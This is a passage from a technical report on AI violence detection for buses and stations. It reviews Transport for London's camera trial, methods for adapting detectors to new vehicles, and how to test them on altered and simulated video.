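The raised-arms rule is sensible as a signal for staff, who can be trained to make the gesture deliberately, but as a violence detector it is likely to raise many false alarms and miss many attacks. Passengers raise their arms to wave, stretch or point, and an attacker can kick, grab or push someone without raising their arms. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* objects that the gesture may only express frustration or help someone get noticed in a crowd.

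The system issued 66 raised-arms alerts, including those from staged tests. Staff reported no workplace violence at the station during the trial, so there were no known attacks on staff to detect. The 66 alerts therefore don't show how many attacks the rule would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

The six weapon alerts in TfL's totals also include tests, and nobody reported a real weapon. To test weapon detection, a police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun through the closed station. TfL was pleased with the results, considering the poor image quality.

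The whole system raised more than 44,000 alerts. It closed about 25,000 automatically, as TfL had set it to do for suspected fare evasion, and sent more than 19,000 to supervisors, an average of 55 a day. Supervisors acknowledged just over 60% of these, some of them hours or days later, and acknowledgements fell towards the end of the trial. Use of the system was voluntary, and some supervisors rarely worked at the station, so false alarms were not the only reason alerts went unanswered.

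TfL switched off several alerts. The software could not distinguish an e-scooter from a child's scooter, or an unfolded folding bicycle from an ordinary one. The scooter and bicycle alerts made up 644 of the 720 alerts about crime and antisocial behaviour. TfL describes the litter alert as very accurate, but switched it off too because the constant reports of newspapers and paper cups frustrated staff. Night staff asked for every alert except the one for people on the tracks to be off while the station was closed.

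Lighting and old cameras limited the system in this trial too. Direct sunlight interfered with detection, and strong shadows across the benches affected some functions. Because the old cameras produced poor pictures, TfL had to restrict most functions to marked areas of each camera's view. It recommends modern digital cameras, which seems reasonable, but it did not install one beside an old camera to measure the improvement.

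Technical failures also stopped detection. In September 2022, shortly before the launch, a device sent video in bursts that overloaded the computer analysing it. The processing rate fell to zero frames per second, and the system went offline daily for several weeks. It also stopped once for several days because its mobile data allowance had run out. TfL then added reports on whether each camera was online and how many frames it was sending. A miss rate that excludes such outages would understate the share of incidents the system misses in service.

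TfL looked for missed events in one area, fare evasion. Its team watched hours of recordings, noted cases the software had missed and used them to improve it. The number of alerts then rose sharply. The same method could measure missed violence, but attacks are so much rarer than fare evasion that the team would have to watch far more video or stage fights.

### What operators planned in 2025 and 2026

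In France, the transport operator RATP asked the Comité d'évaluation for fight detection, and video staff at the rail operator SNCF suggested adding violent acts to the events to be detected. The 2026 law extended the French trial to a longer period and more places, but neither operator has published a field test of violence detection.

TfL's next step was narrower. By early 2025, it was looking for sites where it could repeat a trial from Custom House station on the Docklands Light Railway, according to Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms*. The system in that trial detects people and objects on the tracks, and staff can check its alerts at a glance.

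La Quadrature du Net reports that many French supermarkets use software that analyses customers' movements, although France's highest administrative court and its data protection authority have found it illegal. Parliament considered legalising it in the 2026 law but dropped the proposal.

The best recent field evidence on violence in vehicles still comes from Gallo's 2026 bus trials, which were research trials with staged violence. For ordinary service, no operator discussed here has published both the share of fights missed and the number of false alarms per vehicle per day. A buyer would need both figures to estimate how many staff a system requires.

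## Adapting a detector to a new camera or vehicle

An operator that wants violence detection on a new bus can first try a broadly trained detector unchanged. If it performs poorly, the operator can give the developer ordinary video from the bus to adapt it with. This video is cheap because nobody has to label it. Labelled clips cost more, and a full new dataset costs the most. Most of the expense comes from collecting violent examples, since a bus may run for months without a fight.

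### Vision-language models without retraining

A vision-language model needs no training data from the new site. In October 2025, *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* reported tests of four small models on RWF-2000. Each model described a clip in words, and a text classifier chose the label that best followed from the description. The missed-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the other two figures, which is possible because half the test clips are violent.

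| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Missed-alarm rate | Accuracy with faces blurred | False-alarm rate with faces blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 86.3% | 20.5% | 7% | 81.3% | 31.0% |
| VideoLLaMA-3-7B | 83.3% | 8.5% | 25% | 80.8% | 10.5% |
| NVILA-8B | 82.5% | 14.0% | 21% | 80.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 82.3% | 24.5% | 11% | 77.5% | 33.5% |

The accuracies are close, but VideoLLaMA-3 missed more than three times as many fights as Gemma-3. At its false-alarm rate, Gemma-3 would raise about 2,360 false alarms in a 16-hour day of five-second clips from one camera. The test clips have been public since 2019, so the models' training data may include some of them.

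In a controlled comparison that changed only the faces, blurring made all four models less accurate and increased their false alarms. Distant faces also look blurred, so the models may do worse on people far from the camera, though blurring a face is not the same as lowering the resolution of the whole picture. Replacing whole bodies with computer-generated ones reduced accuracy by 4 to 11 points.

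Thuau and colleagues report their vision-language model results by dataset, not by viewpoint, light or resolution. The best evidence on light is still the earlier test on darkened indoor pictures, whose questions were about rooms and objects, not violence.

Sound can help where the picture is poor, since it does not depend on light or camera angle. In November 2026, *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* reported an F1 of 0.968 for an untuned model given both picture and sound. The 799 test clips come mostly from films and online video, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform with a ceiling camera on a bus. Two people who judged samples of the clips relied on sound or speech for 86% and 94% of those they thought a security operator should see.

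A sound classifier detected a violence-related noise in 76% of the shooting segments where people had relied on sound, but in only 25% of the fighting segments. Adding its output to a text-based system raised F1 by just 0.012. Engine noise on a bus would make fights harder to detect by sound.

### Domain adaptation with unlabelled video

Domain adaptation trains a detector on labelled clips from existing datasets and unlabelled video from the new place. Ciampi, Santiago and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Video Violence Detection in the Wild*, which they described as the first attempt to apply it to violence detection. They adapted their detector to the Bus Violence dataset without using its labels in training.

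Their network classifies a clip from one randomly chosen frame. ResNet-50 turns the frame into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer turns the features into a probability of violence. In the adversarial version of the method, a second classifier receives the same features and learns to tell whether the frame came from the bus or from the labelled dataset. The feature network learns to classify violence correctly while making the second classifier fail:

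loss = violence error − λ × place error

Here λ sets how strongly the feature network is trained to increase the place classifier's error. If training succeeds, the features contain little information about where the frame was filmed.

Another version, minimum class confusion, penalises undecided answers on bus frames. Leaving out its weighting, the penalty for a frame with a violence probability of p is proportional to

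confusion = p × (1 − p)

The penalty is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. It needs no labels, but it can make a network more confident in a wrong answer.

| Labelled training data | Adaptation | Accuracy on the bus | Missed-alarm rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance Camera Fight | None | 54% | 48% | 44% | 0.55 |
| Surveillance Camera Fight | Adversarial | 55% | 51% | 39% | 0.56 |
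| Surveillance Camera Fight | Minimum confusion | 58% | 47% | 45% | 0.63 |
| RWF-2000 | None | 54% | 56% | 34% | 0.58 |
| RWF-2000 | Adversarial | 55% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 |
| RWF-2000 | Minimum confusion | 56% | 37% | 49% | 0.60 |
| Real-Life Violence Situations | None | 54% | 54% | 38% | 0.56 |
| Real-Life Violence Situations | Adversarial | 57% | 59% | 25% | 0.57 |
| Real-Life Violence Situations | Minimum confusion | 61% | 51% | 32% | 0.61 |

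Minimum confusion helped most, but the best result was only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. For a detector trained on RWF-2000, it reduced misses by 19 percentage points but increased false alarms by 15. Lowering the alarm threshold would have produced most of that change.

The network's pre-training probably mattered more than the adaptation. In the 2022 test on the same bus clips, SlowFast reached 76% accuracy and an AUC of 0.90 without any adaptation. In the 2023 experiment, SlowFast reached 55% and 0.62 with the same labelled dataset. Ciampi and colleagues had pre-trained every network only on ImageNet, a collection of still photographs.

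Video from a working bus would also be less useful than the video in this experiment, because almost none of it would show violence. Adversarial training tries to make the features of the labelled clips and the bus clips look alike overall. If half the labelled clips show violence and almost none of the bus clips do, the training can succeed only by making some peaceful bus scenes resemble violence. Matching the bus clips with only the peaceful labelled clips would avoid this.

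### A teacher and a student network

*Overcoming Domain Shift in Violence Detection with Contrastive Consistency Learning* (Xia, Tan and Zhang, 2025) describes a more recent method that uses two copies of the detector, called the teacher and the student. Each copy receives a different altered version of every unlabelled clip. The teacher's version is changed mildly, with about 10% of the picture hidden and the brightness changed by up to 10%. The student's version is changed more, with about 30% of the picture hidden, the brightness set between 50% and 150% of the original, and more peaceful footage mixed in.

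The student learns to give the same answer as the teacher despite the harsher changes. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

teacher = 0.95 × teacher + 0.05 × student

This averaging keeps the teacher's answers steady while the student changes quickly. The student minimises three errors together:

loss = L_label + 0.5 × L_match + 0.3 × L_contrast

L_label is the ordinary classification error on labelled clips. L_match is the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs for the same unlabelled clip. L_contrast pulls the features of similar clips together and pushes those of dissimilar clips apart, much like the loss in the multi-camera method described earlier. Two clips count as similar if the cosine similarity of their features is above 0.7 and as dissimilar if it is below 0.3. Pairs in between are left out of L_contrast.

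Xia and colleagues tested the method with five networks and five datasets. The table shows some results for SCTF, one of the more accurate networks.

| Training data | Test clips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWF-2000 | RWF-2000, darkened | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| RWF-2000 | RWF-2000, partly hidden | 71.8% | 81.3% |
| Real-Life Violence Situations | The same dataset, darkened | 72.0% | 81.8% |
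| Real-Life Violence Situations | The same dataset, partly hidden | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| RWF-2000 | Ice hockey | 73.5% | 81.7% |
| RWF-2000 | Film fights | 76.0% | 84.0% |

Every network improved on every test, by at least 5 points. But the darkened and partly hidden test clips closely resemble the altered clips used to train the student network. The "before" networks were not trained on such clips, so ordinary training on altered clips might have produced part of the gain. The darkening was also mild. It left 40% to 70% of the original brightness and did not add the noise and blur of real night video.

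The hockey and film results are a stronger test because the clips come from different sources. However, the unlabelled clips apparently came from the training datasets, with their labels removed, rather than from hockey or films. The gains therefore show a benefit from more varied training, not from adapting to video of the new place. Xia and colleagues also chose the weights of 0.5 and 0.3 based on accuracy on the hockey and film clips, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

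### Resetting the alarm threshold

The easiest change is to adjust the alarm threshold without retraining the network. Peaceful video from the site is enough to set a threshold that controls false alarms. A bus in service for 16 hours a day records 201,600 two-second clips a week. If the operator accepts ten false alarms a week, the developer sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest score from a week of clips. Someone should watch the ten highest-scoring clips in case one shows a real fight.

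Estimating how many fights the new threshold will miss requires violent clips from the new camera or vehicle, because peaceful clips alone don't provide this information. Suppose peaceful clips from two buses have scores that follow the same bell curve, centred on −1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of −0.25 gives both buses a false-alarm rate of 11%. If scores for violent clips have the same spread but centre on 1.0 in one bus and −0.5 in the other, perhaps because seats hide the blows, the detector misses 11% of violent clips in the first bus and 60% in the second.

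A few examples give only a rough estimate of a detector's miss rate. If the detector misses 4 of 20 staged fights, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. With 40 misses in 200 fights, the range narrows to about 15% to 26%.

The networks that Ciampi and colleagues compared in 2023 show when resetting the threshold can help. One recurrent network trained on Surveillance Camera Fight missed 89% of the violence on the bus, with a false-alarm rate of 4%, but its AUC was 0.68. Assuming bell-shaped score distributions, a new threshold would bring both error rates to about 37%. Video Swin missed only 10% of the violence but raised alarms on 86% of the peaceful clips. Its AUC was 0.50, so moving its threshold would only exchange one kind of error for the other.

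Distance from the camera can make a single threshold unsuitable for a whole vehicle. In Gallo's bus trials, the network scored the same staged fight 0.91 from about 3 m and 0.69 from 6 m. From 9 m, it classified the clip as "no fight" with a confidence of 0.56, which implies a fight score of about 0.44. A threshold of 0.4 would have detected the fight at that distance, but it could also flag many harmless movements. If a person's arms cover too few pixels to show a punch, the clip gets about the same score as a peaceful one, and no threshold can separate them.

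### Retraining with labelled clips

With labelled clips from the site, a developer can retrain part of the network. Gallo first trained only a new final layer. He then trained the upper layers too, but fixed them again if the network began to overfit the training clips. The lower layers, which respond to simple shapes and movements, stayed fixed throughout. Fixing layers limits how much training on a small dataset can degrade the features the network has already learned.

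Large models need a cheaper method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each large grid of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids:

new weights = W + B × A

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At the rank of 8 that Thuau and colleagues used, the matrices B and A together contain 65,536, about 0.4% as many. After this tuning on two public datasets, LLaVA-7B's accuracy rose only from 90.6% to 90.9%, but its AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91. The higher AUC means that the model was better at ranking violent footage above non-violent footage, which gives an operator more room to choose a useful threshold.

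Thuau and colleagues also trained a small 3D network for ten simulated sites. The sites shared the lower layers, but each had its own final layers, trained on an average of about 320 clips. Accuracy was 90.8% and AUC was 0.93. A fleet with several bus models could use the same arrangement, with separate final layers for each bus model. But all ten sites took part in training and drew on just two datasets, so the test does not show how well the network would work at a new site.

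Labelled examples can also be included directly in a vision-language model's prompt. In the 2025 evaluation on UCF-Crime, adding example pictures with descriptions raised average accuracy, most for Gemma-3 and NVILA, but tended to increase false alarms.

### Simulated and staged violence

Video games can provide footage of attacks that would be dangerous to film. In September 2025, Kim and colleagues published GTA-Crime, a set of 532 videos from Grand Theft Auto V. It contains 124 stabbings, 146 shootings and 262 peaceful scenes, each 13 seconds long and recorded from two viewpoints similar to those of surveillance cameras. The software varies the weather, place and time of day, and labels every frame automatically.

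Game footage looks different from real footage, so Kim and colleagues adapted it before training. A fixed network first converts every 16 frames into features, x. An adaptor, G, changes these features, and a discriminator, D, learns to tell them from the features of real video. The adaptor tries to earn high scores for realism:

adaptor loss = −average of D(G(x))

The method matches game stabbings with real fights, game shootings with real shootings, and peaceful game scenes with peaceful real ones, so it needs labelled real clips. The table gives the AUC of five detectors on 56 real videos from UCF-Crime.

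| Detector | Real training video only | Game video added | Adapted game video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM | 0.854 | 0.850 | 0.873 |
| UR-DMU | 0.860 | 0.814 | 0.865 |
| MGFN | 0.826 | 0.794 | 0.836 |
| CLIP-TSA | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| VadCLIP | 0.763 | 0.771 | 0.771 |

Adding adapted game video improved AUC by 0.004 to 0.035. Adding the video without adaptation made three detectors worse. For the two detectors based on CLIP, a network pre-trained on pictures with captions, nearly all the gain came from the extra video rather than the adaptation. Only five of the test videos show fights, so the result is better evidence about shootings than about fights.

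Gallo's full-size bus simulator is closer to the intended use. Its six cameras are in the positions later used on a real bus, and staff from a local transport operator confirmed that the staged attacks were realistic. Gallo then tested three networks on 100 simulator clips.

| Network | Accuracy with public training video | Accuracy with simulator video added |
|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 68% | 89% |
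| R(2+1)D | 67% | 87% |
| X3D | 72% | 90% |

These gains of 18 to 21 points are much larger than those from game footage, but the training and test clips both came from the simulator. The thesis describes a random split balanced by class, not by scene, so the training and test sets may contain different views of the same punch.

On a real 13-metre bus, the final X3D system reached 86.4% accuracy in 53 staged trials and missed 19% of the violent clips. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 91% depending on the camera and the part of the bus. Gallo did not test a network without simulator training in these trials, so the effect of that training on accuracy with real bus video is unknown. Running the public-only X3D on the same recordings would measure it.

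### How far broad training helps

Broad training makes a detector less sensitive to a new place. Pre-training on Kinetics-400, a large collection of everyday actions, raised the F1 score for fights by about 0.06 in all three of Gallo's networks. But, as described earlier, X3D trained only on public datasets still missed far more fights in the simulator than in public clips.

Although vision-language models have far broader training, they also lost accuracy when researchers darkened pictures or blurred faces without changing the scenes. Larger current models would probably lose less, but training cannot recover a punch that the camera did not record.

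### Delay and cost inside a vehicle

Gallo's system runs on a server in the bus. Once a second, it scores the last three seconds of video from each camera, and processing takes 0.62 to 0.95 seconds per stream. Most staged attacks near a camera triggered a detection within a few seconds. The system can wait for several positive scores before raising an alarm, which suppresses brief errors but delays the alarm by about a second for each extra score.

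Thuau and colleagues timed vision-language models on an Nvidia A10, a data-centre graphics card, and the models took an average of 2.2 to 7.2 seconds per clip. Since the clips last about five seconds, the slowest model, Qwen-VL, could not keep up with one camera. Ovis2-8B took 2.4 seconds, so one card could handle two cameras. Running Ovis2-8B on six cameras would need three cards and, judging from the measured energy use, about 15 kWh in a 16-hour day.

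In the two-stage design that Thuau and colleagues recommend, a small network scores the clips first. If it passed only the most suspicious 5% to Ovis2-8B, the large model's processing time would fall to about 2.3 hours a day. But the large model never receives a fight that the small network misses. If the small network misses 10% of fights and the large model misses 7% of those it receives, together they miss about 16%. If the second stage had Gemma-3's false-alarm rate and the two stages' errors were independent, six cameras would still raise about 700 false alarms a day.

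Running the large model on a remote server would save power and equipment on the bus. A five-second clip recorded at 4 megabits per second is about 2.5 megabytes, which uploads quickly over a good mobile connection but can't be sent from a tunnel with no signal. Uploading also takes passengers' images off the vehicle. Gallo's design avoids both problems by keeping the video on board and sending only a short alert, but the model must then be small enough to run on the bus's own computer.

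## Testing on recorded, altered and simulated video

After adapting a detector to a bus, the developer needs to know how often it still fails and under which conditions. A single average can hide a high failure rate in one condition. If a detector misses 2% of fights in eight conditions and 60% in a ninth, its miss rate averaged over the nine conditions is only 8.4%, although the ninth condition may occur every night.

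### The test plan

The plan begins with the stated operating conditions, which are the range of viewpoints, light levels, distances and crowd sizes for which the developer says the detector works. Engineers of automated vehicles call the equivalent range the operational design domain. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) divides it into fixed features such as road type, changing ones such as weather and light, and moving ones such as pedestrians. Outside this range, the vehicle should either not drive itself or promptly fall back to a safe manoeuvre.

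A violence detector could display "not monitoring" when the picture is too dark, so that staff don't take a lack of alerts as a sign that nobody is fighting. Tests should still count fights during those periods as missed, because otherwise a detector that shut down every evening could score well.

Next, the developer chooses a few levels of each condition, including the hardest ones within the stated range. For a city bus they might be:

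| Condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Front corner | Rear corner | Overhead |
| Light | Daylight | Cabin lights at night | Near-infrared at night |
| Distance to the fight | 3 m | 6 m | 9 m |
| People in view | 2 | 10 | 30 |

Distance stands in for resolution here because a sharper camera often makes little difference. For a given number of people in view, the number standing between the camera and the fight should stay the same at every distance, so that occlusion doesn't change along with resolution.

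The test video should not share any cameras, vehicles, people or software alterations with the training video. If the developer trained the detector on artificially darkened clips, for example, a test on clips darkened by the same program will be too easy.

Violent and peaceful test clips should also come from the same cameras and conditions. If the peaceful clips are sharper, a detector could score well just by recognising poor picture quality. *Auditing Observation-Quality Shortcuts in the Evaluation of Person-Centered Motion* (2026) examines this problem in UCF-Crime. It balances the clips by how reliably software could detect people, locate their joints and track them, then tests whether people's movements still distinguish incidents from normal scenes.

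The developer sets the alarm threshold using other video before scoring any test clip. Otherwise, they could set it just below the lowest score among the fights in the test clips and report no misses. The test plan should also specify how soon after a fight starts an alarm must come to count as a detection.

Tests should use the exact software version that will run in the vehicle. Developers often speed up a network by merging parts of the picture that look redundant. In *Later Is Better*, Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026) found that this hardly affects accuracy on clean still images but reduces it noticeably more on damaged ones.

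Finally, the developer reports the missed-alarm and false-alarm rates for each tested combination of conditions and identifies the worst combination. Chance partly determines which result is worst. If the true miss rate were 10% in each of nine combinations, with 59 fights in each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 16%. Testing the worst combination again on new clips gives a fairer estimate.

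### Three sources of test video

When several cameras of the same model record a staged fight at once, the people, punches and light are the same in every recording, so any difference in detection results comes from where the cameras are mounted. The effects of light and crowding are harder to isolate because the actors have to repeat the fight for each condition, and no two performances are identical.

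Simultaneous recordings also make small tests more informative. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 200 fights on camera A and 36 of 200 on camera B. If the cameras recorded different fights and their positions were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If both cameras recorded the same 200 fights, the developer can ignore those with the same result on both. Suppose that leaves 24 fights, 20 missed only on B and 4 only on A. If the positions were equally good, each of these fights would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.15% of the time.

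Actors hold back their punches and know where the cameras are, so staged fights can't be used to measure how often a detector misses real attacks. They are more useful for comparing conditions or ruling out a detector that misses even obvious fights.

Altered clips can show real attacks. Software darkens, blurs, shrinks or compresses a recording while everything else stays the same, so any change in the detector's score comes from the alteration. Compression is the easiest to imitate because the developer can use the camera's encoder and settings. People who have not seen the originals should watch the altered clips to find the point at which nobody could recognise the fight. A good result shows only that the detector still works under that alteration.

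In a simulation, the developer controls camera position, light, crowding and movement, and knows the correct label for every scene in advance. Simulation can also produce combinations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. But simulated people and images differ from real ones, so simulation is more useful for finding possible failures than for proving that a detector works.

### Benchmarks of damaged video

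Researchers have tested action recognition on altered video much more thoroughly than violence detection. Their usual measure is relative robustness:

relative robustness = 1 − (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy) ÷ clean accuracy

This equals damaged accuracy divided by clean accuracy. A network that falls from 80% to 60% has a relative robustness of 0.75.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an early benchmark, applied 12 kinds of damage at five strengths to clips from 200 classes of the Kinetics collection. The table shows average accuracy over the five strengths for SlowFast, the 3D network from the bus tests, and TimeSformer, a transformer (a network that learns which parts of the video to relate to one another).

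| Damage | SlowFast | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 82.2% |
| Photon noise | 33.4% | 74.7% |
| Fog | 40.7% | 55.3% |
| Changed contrast | 46.5% | 62.7% |
| Motion blur | 54.9% | 70.8% |
| Compression at a constant rate factor | 59.1% | 73.0% |
| Lost data packets | 62.2% | 75.4% |
| Changed frame rate | 68.5% | 81.1% |
| Average of all 12 kinds | 54.3% | 71.4% |
| Relative robustness | 0.785 | 0.869 |

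Noise halved SlowFast's accuracy but lowered TimeSformer's by less than eight percentage points. Training on video with one kind of damage seldom improved accuracy on other kinds. When Yi and colleagues added random noise to the training video of a smaller 3D network, its accuracy on photon noise rose from 47.7% to 61.9%, but its accuracy on fog fell from 40.5% to 28.7%.

*A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2022) tested six networks on 18 kinds of alteration at five strengths. Some alterations shuffled, reversed or froze the frames. On Kinetics-400, SlowFast kept 93% of its accuracy after these changes, so it evidently recognised most actions without the correct order of events. It kept only 48% on Something-Something, a collection in which pushing and pulling differ mainly in direction. A punch and a pat on the shoulder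 also differ mostly in movement, so results on Kinetics may be too optimistic for violence detection.

Some, but not all, newer networks tolerate damaged video better. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) tested large pre-trained networks on videos of kitchen activities with six kinds of damage at three strengths. The best, V-JEPA 2.1, kept 87% of its 79.2% accuracy on undamaged video, or 97% when elastic distortion, which warps the picture, was excluded. VideoPrism, also recent, kept only 66% of its 34.1% accuracy on undamaged video.

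Alrasheed and colleagues also hid parts of the video. A moving block reduced V-JEPA 2.1's accuracy by only 3%. When they removed many small patches, its accuracy was 61.1% at the harshest level, while VideoMAEv2's fell to 8.8%. A plain block doesn't touch anyone or resemble an arm, so hiding parts of the video this way is only a rough substitute for a crowd.

In October 2026, Cha and colleagues reported results for VideoMAE on 2,500 Kinetics clips at the strongest of five damage levels. Its accuracy on undamaged video was 76.8%. With a shortcut that saved about 20% of the computation, its accuracy averaged 66.2% over six kinds of damage and was 50.0% with photon noise. The shortcut probably caused some of the loss, but photon noise was still by far the most harmful of the six.

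The most direct evidence on violence detection comes from *RobustA* (AlMarri, Liaqat and colleagues, 2025), which altered the test videos of XD-Violence. It measured average precision, the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the violence. XDVioDet, a detector that uses picture and sound, scored 78.4% on the original videos, 58.7% with fog added to every picture and 52.5% with the contrast of every picture altered.

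AlMarri and colleagues' own detector scores picture and sound separately and gives the picture less weight when its features differ from those of clean training video. Its average precision fell from 80.0% to 69.2% with altered contrast. Sound would help less on a noisy bus and not at all on cameras without microphones. Average precision covers many thresholds, so these figures don't show how many alarms a detector with a fixed threshold would miss.

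Vision-language models have similar problems. In *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, He and Boo (2026) report that realistic weather, occlusion and camera movement reduced these models' accuracy by up to 35%.

Relative robustness, which is accuracy on damaged clips divided by accuracy on clean ones, can be misleading. One of Yi and colleagues' networks, trained only on foggy video, scored 1.005 because its accuracy on clean clips was just 41.6%. The same design trained on clean video scored 0.834 but was far more accurate on both clean and damaged clips. The measure works even less well for yes-or-no decisions. On a balanced set of clips, a violence detector that falls from 90% accuracy to 50% is no better than guessing, yet its relative robustness is 0.56. Missed-alarm and false-alarm rates avoid this problem.

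Damage levels also differ between programs. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compared two programs' versions of "Gaussian blur" and found that their levels 1 to 5 do not match. They recommend measuring how much each level changes the picture. One such measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ average squared change in pixel value)

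An average squared change of 650 gives a PSNR of 20 decibels, and a higher PSNR means less damage. Videos with the same PSNR are not necessarily equally difficult for a detector, but publishing the PSNR would at least let another laboratory repeat the test. Becker and colleagues also warn that a detector can pass a Gaussian blur test and still fail on blur from movement or poor focus.

*Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) criticises the many benchmarks that damage each frame separately, because they don't capture how real video deteriorates over time. Schiappa and colleagues collected 4,708 real clips with unusual lighting, scenery, people or occlusion. In 2022 they tested two networks on these clips and found that they were generally not robust. Researchers who test on altered video therefore also need to test on real recordings made in difficult conditions.

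### Why software cannot easily fake a new viewpoint or a real night

Schiappa and colleagues' "camera motion" tests rotated and cropped videos, which does not change the camera's viewpoint. The tests therefore measured tolerance of a tilted or shaking camera, not of a camera mounted in a different place.

When a camera moves, near objects shift more than distant ones. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 1 m sideways shifts a fist 3 m away and a seat 5 m away by different amounts:

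fist = 1,000 × 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 333 pixels

seat = 1,000 × 1 ÷ 5 = 200 pixels

The software would need the distance of every pixel to shift it correctly. The move also uncovers a strip of the seat, up to 133 pixels wide, that the fist and arm had hidden. The original camera did not record that strip, so the software has to invent it, along with any hidden hands or faces.

Generative image editors can add details to a scene, but they may also change the event. Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tried them on simulated car interiors in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, and the editors sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed a frontal view to a side view. In a test of violence detection, moving an arm could make a punch look like a wave.

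Night footage is also hard to imitate with daylight clips because longer exposures at night blur movement. A daylight camera recording 30 frames per second with an exposure of 1/500 s collects light for only 6% of the time, so it captures almost none of the movement that would blur a fist in a night frame. The developer can approximate this blur more closely by filming at 240 frames per second with the shutter open nearly all the time and averaging each group of eight frames into one. Noise should then be added before the camera's noise reduction and compression are applied, because both change how the noise looks.

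Near-infrared footage is even harder to imitate, because a colour recording doesn't capture how much near-infrared light each fabric reflects. The common "brightness" alteration doesn't help either, because it makes pictures lighter in the standard set of image alterations that Alrasheed and colleagues used.

### Searching simulated car interiors for mistakes

In July 2026, Sorokin and Friedl presented ISU-Test, a program that searches simulated car interiors for scenes that vision-language models describe wrongly. It varies:

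- the driver's sex, facial expression, height, weight, T-shirt colour and seat belt
- whether the driver holds a phone, and where
- the child seat, its direction and whether a child is in it
- the position, angle and colour of a suitcase
- a phone, a cola bottle and a can on the passenger seat
- the cabin lights and three levels of outside light

ISU-Test first renders random scenes and tests the model with multiple-choice questions about them. The score for a scene is the total weight of the questions the model answers correctly. Eight questions, including those about the seat belt and the child, have a weight of 0.10 each. Four less important questions, such as the one about facial expression, have a weight of 0.05 each, so a perfect score is 1.

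A genetic algorithm then favours scenes that score low and differ from the others. It creates new scenes from them by changing single features, such as switching off the cabin lights, or by combining features of two scenes. It repeats this until the testing time runs out. The table compares this search with random scenes.

| Model | Any mistake, random scenes | Any mistake, search | Score of 0.8 or less, random scenes | Score of 0.8 or less, search |
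|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 71.7% | 88.2% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 38.2% | 60.0% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| BMW prototype | 37.2% | 66.5% | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 30.0% | 61.7% | 2.3% | 14.2% |

The search was most useful for finding serious errors, such as two wrong answers to important questions. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, it found them ten times as often as random testing did. MoonDream2, a much smaller model, made at least one mistake in every scene. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

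The search results do not show how often a model fails in ordinary cars, because the algorithm concentrates on difficult scenes. Random scenes give a better estimate, but only if their mix of lighting, luggage and passengers resembles that of real journeys.

The most common mistake for Gemini-2.5-Flash and the BMW prototypes was getting the direction of the baby seat wrong, which accounted for up to 45% of errors. GPT-5-Chat's most common mistake was describing a happy driver as serious.

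Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car with three volunteers and a baby doll, which took up to six hours. Independent reviewers agreed that every real scene matched its simulated version. The lighter BMW prototype was right on both versions or wrong on both 89% of the time. Its results often differed between versions for luggage partly hidden by the front seats and for a seat belt across a black shirt.

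Sorokin and Friedl conclude that simulated failures largely carry over to real cars, but the 89% figure alone is weak evidence for this. If the model were right 94% of the time in each version and its mistakes were completely unrelated, the results would still match 89% of the time:

0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89

A better measure would be how many of the simulated mistakes recurred in the real car.

For violence detection, the larger limitation is that ISU-Test uses single still images of one car model. It varies light but not camera position, resolution or the number of adults, and it contains no violence. An extended version could vary who attacks whom, from which seat and how fast. The search could use the detector's scores to find misses, by favouring violent scenes that score low, and false alarms, by favouring peaceful scenes that score high.

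Such a search would need much more computation, because 600 two-second clips at 30 frames per second require 36,000 images instead of 600. Realistic contact would also be hard to simulate, since ISU-Test uses simplified animation without physics even for a driver holding a phone. The developer could limit both problems by using simulation only to find suspicious combinations, then staging those with actors.

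### How many clips a test needs

Suppose a detector misses 5% of violent clips. If the clips are independent, the chance that it catches all of *n* clips is 0.95ⁿ. The developer needs enough clips to make this chance less than 5%:

0.95⁵⁸ = 5.1%

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

If a detector misses none of 59 independent clips, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. The same claim requires 93 clips if the detector misses one, and 124 if it misses two. The developer has to fix the number of allowed misses before testing, or they could keep adding clips until the result looked good enough.

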